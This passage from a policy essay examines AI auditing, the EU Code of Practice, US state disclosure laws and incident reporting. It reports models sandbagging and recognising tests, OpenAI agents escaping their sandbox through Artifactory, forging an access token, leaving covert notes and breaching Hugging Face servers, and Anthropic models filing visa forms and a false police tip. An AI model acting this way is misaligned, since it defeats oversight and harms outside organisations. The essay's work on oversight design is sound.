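The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino links the last of these to disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had reported their own incidents.

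All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text states only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report describing the accord as "nonbinding". The task force has also told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

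The dates set a deadline for hiring auditors but, as Stan observes, not for the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December 2026, receive its first report in 2028 and still meet every deadline on the list. The order is also odd, because the auditors arrive a month before there are any minimum standards to check against. The companies will write those standards themselves. An auditor might usefully point out gaps in a draft, but one that helps to write the standards will later be auditing its own work.

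The auditors' purpose is also unclear. Under the accord, they assess whether the controls are working. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that each company will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor could check the controls largely from procedures and logs, but would need access to the model to monitor its safety. The difference matters if the model is deceptive, because a monitoring control can work as designed and still miss what the model does.

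The board committee is the most promising part of the design. It gives the auditor someone to report to other than the managers who are in a hurry to launch, and it is responsible for making sure the company fixes what the auditor finds. But directors answer to the same company, and none of the four layers sends a bad report to a regulator or the public.

### What happened when factories chose their auditors

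Economists have tested this conflict of interest in a randomised experiment, though not on AI companies. Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves.

The system had strong formal safeguards. The regulator certified auditors and recertified them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But the market still rewarded leniency. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant,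 the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new regime, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
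- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low one. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false report, a drop of 23 percentage points. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

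Several audit firms worked under both regimes at once, 15 of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two regimes and found that the same auditor reported more truthfully where the plant did not choose or pay it. The improvement therefore did not come simply from the new regime attracting more honest firms. This is evidence against any scheme that relies on picking reputable auditors. It is also evidence against relying on licensing alone, because every auditor in the study had a licence.

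Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose financial ties, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and auditing. They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. The Gujarat results suggest that payment should be among the highest priorities, because certification and rotation were already in place there and had not been enough.

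How much of this would transfer to AI is uncertain. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. They introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat visits or accuracy bonuses accounted for most of the effect, though they do have non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped. Copying only the cheapest part may therefore not produce the same result.

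The biggest difference between auditing a chimney and evaluating a model is that the model may try to pass. An engineer who returns to a chimney a week later can measure the smoke and learn whether the auditor told the truth. If a model hides a skill, the second evaluator may get the same misleading score as the first. Repeat testing would catch an auditor that skipped runs or misreported transcripts, but not a model that fooled both testers. It mattered that the repeat visits in Gujarat were unannounced, because plants knew the dates of ordinary audits in advance and could have switched on their filters for the day. A model that recognises tests could change its behaviour even when a test is unannounced.

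Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that may offer a way to check evaluators. An inspector's employer secretly changes the thing being inspected and sees whether the inspector reports the change. This was impractical for factory smoke, so repeat visits served as a substitute. It is quite practical for AI. A regulator could secretly include a model trained to underperform among those an evaluator tests, and pay a bonus if the evaluator finds the hidden skill. Even an imperfect check would reward evaluators for searching thoroughly.

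Scale is another problem. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year and 34 in the second, and the plants they audited were similar. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more qualified evaluators, so random assignment would have few evaluators to choose from. An AI evaluator may also care less about its fee than about getting early access to the next model. Central payment doesn't address this dependence unless the evaluator also has a right to access that the developer can't withdraw.

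Finally, the Gujarat regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, and it kept the harshest measures for readings far above the limit. Plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. The White House accord has no comparable penalties, so truthful audits under it might not change the companies' behaviour.

### How much an audit can assure

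Two audits of the same company can differ enormously in depth, but a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell how thorough the audit was. A group led by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine more of the organisation, including internal deployment, information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

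Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Level 2 uses more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements, and the paper sets it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company they are auditing, so no audit available today can do so.

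Level 4 would not close the testing gap either, because a completely candid company can still have a sandbagging model. The design takes account of this by having auditors cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and protect their criteria against gaming. But a high level is mainly evidence that the disclosure gap has narrowed, so a regulator that used the levels in a rule would need a separate statement of how well the tests work on a sandbagging model.

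Access this deep alarms developers, since it could include a model's internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Another idea is to have an AI system analyse or summarise material too sensitive to share directly. This seems less suitable when the model may deceive, because if the summariser is closely related to the audited model, the auditors are relying on the honesty of the kind of system they came to check.

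The proposal would also require each audit finding to list its assumptions and lapse when they fail, because changes in the model, the surrounding software and users' habits can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would occasionally review slow-changing matters such as governance in depth, conduct new reviews after a release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring in between. The full report would go to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and the public would get a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

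Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and would gain from more auditing. That is a reason for someone else to decide how much auditing the law should require, but not a reason to reject the scheme, since the paper openly describes what auditors can't yet do. The accord's signatories have not committed to any particular level of auditing.

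### Terms of access in Europe and Australia

European rules already give outside evaluators stronger backing. Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies to models that pose systemic risk. Besides running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment before its release.

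The evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Information can include relevant training data and past test results. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, and evaluators should have enough computing power and engineering help to repeat runs and find software bugs that might artificially lower a score. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without express permission. This restriction matters because stored test questions could end up in training data and teach the next model to recognise tests.

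Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are assessing, proper information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. If the developer concludes that the risk is unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and reassess the model, but a poor result doesn't automatically lead to a ban.

The main weakness is how much the developer decides. It appoints the evaluator, and the Code qualifies most forms of deep access with "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues object that the Code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. A developer could give an evaluator little more than the model's answers and argue that this was enough for the risk in question.

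Under one of the two exemptions, a developer may go without an external evaluator if it has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The think tank interface had recommended a similar exemption for the Code. Its *Position Statement* proposed outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a fruitless four-week search. It also recommended that the EU's AI Office accredit evaluators, whereas the Code just lists the qualifications they need.

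The other exemption is more troubling where models may deceive. A developer can skip external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on a set of lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. A sandbagging model would easily meet that condition, so a low score that ought to prompt a closer look could instead help exempt the model from external evaluation. Other conditions reduce this risk. The developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference in the models' design, capabilities or tendencies that could materially increase the risk. But the developer makes that judgement, and the model may have misled it. Requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the comparison would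 close most of this loophole at modest cost.

The AI Act backs the Code with enforcement powers. From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A European developer that gives its evaluators too little information or access may therefore have to answer to the Commission, which can examine the model itself.

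Australia plans to require every frontier AI company that operates there to allow independent evaluation of its models and keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November 2026. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. The plan followed an incident in June in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health system.

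The government calls the planned legislation the Australian AI Standards, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. It had set no date for introducing a bill when it announced the plan (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). A duty to "allow" evaluation could mean that the regulator sends in an evaluator of its choice, or that the company hires one and files the report. The Gujarat study gives the drafters good reason to have the regulator choose the evaluator.

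### Splitting the work

A developer's own team is fast and well informed but not independent, while a government institute is independent but tends to be slower and less well informed, so it makes sense to give them different jobs. The internal team would test continuously and hand over its methods and results. The regulator would assign each developer a licensed auditor for a fixed term, paid from a common fund that developers finance, and the law would guarantee the auditor access. The government institute would repeat a sample of the auditors' work, occasionally plant a model with a known hidden skill to check whether evaluators find it, and run tests that involve classified knowledge of weapons. Stationing officials inside companies would be worth the cost only at the few that use powerful models internally for long periods before release.

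Developers could fairly object to assigned auditors. A random draw could force a company to reveal its most valuable secrets to a firm whose security it doubts, and one leak could do more harm than a mediocre audit. Letting companies reject an auditor on security grounds, with reasons the regulator can check, would address much of this concern. The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues list growing quickly without losing quality among the field's most urgent problems, and six large companies are now trying to hire an auditor by the same December 31 deadline.

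## What developers can be required to disclose

Because there are so few qualified auditors, most of what outsiders know about a frontier model will come from its developer for some time. Three American states now require developers to publish some of this information and send some to officials. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing California's law, explains the reasoning behind it. Lawmakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. California therefore trusts companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies the job of checking.

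### Three laws on one template

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul thought its duties too broad and vague. In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (DWT, 2026) compares the two laws. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit start only in 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts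 Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The three laws use the same thresholds. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the operations used in any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that only builds products on someone else's model does not fall into either category.

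Large developers must make nearly all the disclosures about risk. A start-up with revenue of $400 million could train a model as capable as anyone's, and its release report would need to include only a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The legislature conceded in the act that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

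The laws also cover only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. The pathogen model would qualify, but a model that flatters its users or exaggerates how much work it has done would not, unless doing so could contribute to harm on that scale.

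CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks. An executive order by President Trump may weaken that consensus, because it directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

### The routine duties

The first duty of large developers is to publish a safety framework. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the framework to address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased models. Another topic, the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight, bears directly on deception. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material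 change within 30 days, with a justification.

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the framework and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage risks. A framework could commit the company to weekly tests for sandbagging, or it could leave the subject out. Because the company must comply with whatever it has written, a vague sentence is legally safer than a firm promise. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is a little stricter. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics, and it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. California's agency has no comparable power, so New York is more likely to set a minimum standard on deception.

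A developer must publish the transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains these summaries meets the requirement. For the pathogen model, the developer might write that it asked 100 questions, that the model answered 27 correctly and that an outside firm got a similar result. This would be true and lawful, but readers would not learn how hard the testers tried or whether the model identified the questions as a likely test.

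A company doesn't have to issue a transparency report for a model it keeps for its own use, because the laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers instead send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company may choose another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the state's office has to agree to it.

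The public sees none of these summaries. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal assessments public, but late amendments made them confidential and exempt from public-records requests. The phrase "any assessment" is also a weakness, because a company that has done little assessment has little to send. An official might notice a thin summary, but California's emergency services office, which receives the summaries, is required to report each year only on incidents. New York's office may tell the governor and legislative leaders anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so lawmakers there could learn in general terms what the summaries contain.

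Finally, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer deceived by its own model is probably protected if its belief was reasonable. The standard for reasonableness may well rise. A few years ago, a company could hardly have been faulted for publishing a passing result without asking whether the model had recognised the test, but after the findings of 2026, a court might expect it to have checked.

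Companies may redact any of these publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 53 does not give officials a routine right to read that version.

### The European model report

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model that poses systemic risk on the market. They describe how they trained the model, how they intend it to behave, how they evaluated it, and what access internal and external testers had. They also explain why they consider the risks acceptable, with what safety margin, and under what foreseeable conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The description of intended behaviour is especially useful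 for detecting deception, because nobody can identify scheming without knowing how the developer intended the model to behave.

The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can then read what the model wrote instead of relying on a summary, but five samples may be too few. In UK AISI's sabotage tests, the early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases. At that rate, five random samples would contain at least one such mention only about half the time (1 − 0.873^5 = 0.49). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so when it is unclear whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

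Officials therefore see much more in Europe than in the American states, but the public may see less. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

| Document | What reaches the public | What only the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (three states) | The framework, with redactions | Nothing more as a matter of routine |
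| Transparency report (three states) | Summaries of risk assessments, results and the role of outside evaluators, with redactions | Nothing more as a matter of routine |
| Assessments of internal use (three states) | Nothing | A summary, normally every three months |
| Model report (EU Code) | A summary, where necessary for systemic risk | The full report |

Illinois will add a published audit report in 2028. The engrossed bill, a version that preceded the signed act, gives the auditor unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the law (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with its disclosure duties, so an honest developer with a sandbagging model could get a clean audit. The same version requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, which would make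 developers easier to compare.

Ordinary users mostly get a different kind of disclosure, a notice that they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Users can't learn from this notice which models mislead, because honest and deceptive models carry the same one. The bot-or-not laws that Park and colleagues proposed have the same limitation.

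### What a disclosure about deception could contain

A regulator that wanted to know about deception would have to ask about it explicitly. The table uses invented figures to show how the developer of the pathogen model might answer.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which tests did you run, and how often do they fail? | The model got 27 of 100 questions right. We trained another copy to hide the skill, and the same test missed it in 6 of 20 attempts. |
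| Are there signs of evaluation awareness? | The model mentioned a possible test in 18% of test runs and 2% of comparable real sessions. When we removed the cues that suggested a test, its score rose from 27 to 44. |
| Could any training choices hide misconduct? | For part of training we penalised the model for writing about rule-breaking in its reasoning. |
| What access did outside evaluators have? | They had 20 working days, the written reasoning and a version without safeguards. They did not have the model's internal activations. |
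| What are the known gaps? | We did not test tasks that take longer than eight hours. |
| How confident are you? | We put the chance that the model lacks the skill at 40%, mainly because of the score of 44. |

Given the score of 44, the developer should not release the model without extra safeguards. The state laws would require the developer to summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but neither the ten topics nor the contents of the transparency report require it to run the comparison that produced the score.

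An outsider who reads a model's reasoning and finds it innocent needs to know whether the developer trained the reasoning to look that way. A model punished for writing about cheating may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing about it. The measured miss rate was 6 in 20, which matches the 30% assumed in the earlier arithmetic.

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports come closest to a disclosure of this kind. They address the risk that a model, acting on its own, sabotages work and so contributes to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts that risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

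The report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows how an outside review can make a redacted document more useful. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, dated 11 February 2026, along with other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) sets out Anthropic's case and what the company redacted for the public, then assesses the evidence and the reasoning separately. METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places. It also reviewed a revised text of 3 March. METR (2026) promised to publish another review if the updated public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions.

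So readers who cannot see the redacted passages know that someone outside the company has read them, and what that person thought of the evidence. The state laws require much less. A developer could comply by stating in one sentence how far METR was involved, without ever publishing the review.

"Very low" is imprecise, and one reader may take it to mean one in a thousand where another takes it to mean one in a million. Also, because METR was reviewing Anthropic's case, a model that had misled Anthropic during testing could have misled METR through the test results.

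The practice is also voluntary, and it has already lapsed once. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review but had not. The company's report covered events only up to 15 July, which Zvi considers a long gap at the current pace. Zvi could also only guess why Anthropic was holding back a model the commentary calls "Model 2", suggesting that it might be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release.

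### When silence is bad news

According to a well-known economic argument, none of this needs a law. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that companies with good news will disclose it voluntarily, and that customers will then read silence as bad news.

Suppose five developers' models mislead users 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the time. Customers know the rates but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes anything, customers assume the average, 6%, for every model. The developer at 2% can do better by publishing its rate, so it does. The average among the silent developers is now 7%, so the developer at 4% publishes too. That raises the average to 8%, and the developer at 6% publishes. The developer at 8% follows, because customers would otherwise assume 9%. Only the developer at 10% stays silent, and customers can infer its rate.

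The argument assumes that every developer knows its own rate, that customers know it does, that publishing is cheap, and that false claims are impossible. Most of these assumptions are doubtful when AI systems may deceive.

Suppose first that there is an even chance that any given developer has never measured its rate. Developers that have measured 2%, 4% or 6% still publish, but those that have measured 8% or 10% can stay silent, because customers cannot tell them apart from developers that never measured. Customers therefore assume a rate of about 6.9% for every silent developer, including those that measured 10%. That figure is the weighted average of the half of all developers that never measured, whose rates average 6%, and the fifth that measured 8% or 10%, whose rates average 9%.

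A developer that is wrong about its own model does more damage. If the most deceptive model recognises tests and behaves well in them, its developer measures a deception rate of 2% and publishes it in good faith. Every developer then discloses, as the theory predicts, and customers choose the most deceptive model because it has the best figure.

If outsiders can't check the claims, a dishonest developer whose model deceives in 10% of tests can report 2%. Customers who expect this will ignore all such figures, including accurate ones. Even accurate figures may be impossible to compare, because each company picks its own tests and easier tests produce lower rates. A ban on false statements helps prevent false reports, but it doesn't stop companies from choosing easy tests.

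California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Although this is a political finding rather than a measurement, it fits the weaker version of the theory better than the original. The Assembly committee's list of the bill's supporters also fits the weaker version better, because it includes Anthropic, which was already publishing a good deal. A developer that expects to compare well has reason to want its rivals to disclose too, though Anthropic may have had other motives.

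### Objections to compulsory disclosure

Trade secrets and security are serious objections to disclosure when the subject is deception. A detailed account of how a company catches sandbagging could help a competitor or, if it ended up in training data, help the next model recognise the test. Prompts that bring out a dangerous skill shouldn't be public. But these are reasons to decide who should see each item, and they apply much less to miss rates or descriptions of evaluators' access than to the tests themselves.

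Developers can use redactions to hide embarrassing results as well as sensitive ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a simple check on this. It opens with a statement that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly notes otherwise. A law could require a similar statement from an outside reader whenever a developer redacts a safety document. This would take little effort and reveal no secrets.

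Other critics expect disclosures without substance. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", when catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement to meet opponents' concerns.

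By contrast, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This argument has some merit. A statute written in 2024 might have fixed a list of tests that the models of 2026 recognise as tests, and developers would still be reporting the results. But disclosure rules can keep up with the technology without leaving the contents entirely to the company. A regulator could fix the questions, such as the six in the table, leave the methods open and accept "not measured" as an answer. Readers could then see what had been omitted, which they can't do with a free-form summary.

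The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure penalises the developers that test most thoroughly. A developer that runs ten thousand adversarial tests will find more alarming behaviour than one that runs a hundred, and journalists may not adjust for the difference. Commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online explainer, raise a related worry about the law's ban on false statements, which is that companies may find it safest not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. Others reply that companies can't stay completely silent because the law requires summaries of risk assessments, and that it exempts good-faith statements. This reply seems right for the required documents, but it doesn't cover interviews and blog posts, where a cautious lawyer might still advise an engineer to keep quiet.

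Compulsory disclosure can even reduce the incentive to test. In the example with five developers, customers will, on average, estimate a rate of 5.1% for a developer that measures its rate and may withhold bad results, compared with 6.9% for one that doesn't measure. Developers therefore have a reason to measure. If the law forces them to publish whatever they find, customers will see the true rate of a developer that measures, which averages 6%, and will assume that one that never measured is also average, at 6%. A developer can then expect no gain from paying for the test.

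Developers who have to publish test results should therefore also have to test. The state laws come close to requiring this, since a company must describe in its framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then follow that framework, but the company still decides how thoroughly to test. Regulators could set a minimum amount of testing for deception and require each developer to report the number of runs and hours of searching beside every failure rate. They could also require all large developers to run a common set of tests, with the wording kept confidential, so that a company that searches further on its own doesn't look worse on the figures that customers compare.

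## Reporting incidents in which a model deceives or escapes control

Even after thorough testing, a model can behave in ways its developer didn't expect. Incident reporting is meant to quickly alert people who can act, such as officials, other developers and possible victims. Lawmakers have to decide which incidents developers must report and how soon.

### What California counts as a critical safety incident

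SB 53 obliges developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Unlike most of the act's disclosure duties, this one applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. The text reproduced by AGORA lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model works) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
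- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments restricted the clauses on weights and loss of control to cases of death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore copy a model's weights, or the model could copy itself to a server abroad, and the developer would not have to report it unless someone was killed or injured, or the model had also deceived the developer.

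The act doesn't define "deceptive techniques" or specify the baseline for measuring the increase in catastrophic risk. The developer's own last assessment seems the natural baseline, but then a developer that had already rated the risk as high would have less to report than one that had rated it as negligible.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

The best-documented incident began in training, two months before anyone outside OpenAI knew of it. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May 2026 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It attacked Artifactory, the software that supplied agents with approved code packages. The attack failed, but the agent wrote a file there. Other agents began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, which grew into a message board. On 26 May agents used a flaw in the software to reach the internet. An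 internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around the same time.

A month later, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known routes and told the software's maker about the flaw. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

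By 8 July agents had found another way out. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, and inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions. Between 10 and 13 July they used exposed user credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would measure the models' full ability.

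Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face the next day to have some credentials revoked. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, reports that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials because they had been used in the attack. That was how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI published a first account on 21 July.

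None of these accounts calls the agents' behaviour deception. OpenAI (2026) describes the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to assess the models' behaviour, found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies and made less effort to avoid humans. Evading a check can involve misleading whoever relies on it, but it doesn't have to.

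### Twenty visa applications

Anthropic's incident was much milder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test used the public form on the State Department's website to file one application for a non-immigrant US visa in May 2026 and 19 more in August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a different model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder.

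Anthropic discovered the activity in late September, about four months after the first visa application. It told the State Department a week or two later, on 8 October, and published a report the next day. Anthropic has since switched off some of the live web access that models have during tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations affected, partly at their request. One of its categories is submitting a sensitive form on a real website when the model should not have. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the intrusions it had reported in July and September. The government called the activity "unauthorized and fraudulent". This phrase describes the effect on the agencies but does not establish that the model was trying to mislead anyone, since a model may file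 a form because its task seems to call for it.

### The deception clause applied to three cases

In a third case, the developer of the hypothetical pathogen model investigates why the model's score rose from 27 to 44 once the test cues were gone, and concludes that it was sandbagging.

| Element of the clause | Hugging Face intrusion | Visa applications | Sandbagging (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
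| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Uncertain | No sign of this | Yes, once the developer has ruled out other explanations |
| Aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring | Yes | No sign of this | Arguable, because a capability test is not obviously a control |
| Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably | No | Yes, if the hidden skill is serious |
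| Must the developer report it? | Only if the agents' methods count as deceptive | No | Probably, if the developer ever finds out |

OpenAI's agents defeated its controls, but that isn't the same as deceiving the people who rely on those controls. The strongest evidence of deception is from late June, when an agent gained administrator rights by submitting a forged access token that Artifactory wrongly accepted. A court might call forgery a deceptive technique, or it might decide that the legislature had in mind models that mislead people and that tricking software is ordinary hacking.

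The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because ExploitGym is designed to elicit attacks, but not attacks on OpenAI's own network. A company lawyer could reply that such attacks are a foreseeable result of prompting models to pursue "advanced exploitation", but that argument wouldn't cover the events of May, which happened in training. The act lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and evading the developer's control as ways a model could cause a catastrophe. The agents did both, although nothing suggests damage anywhere near the act's threshold of $1 billion.

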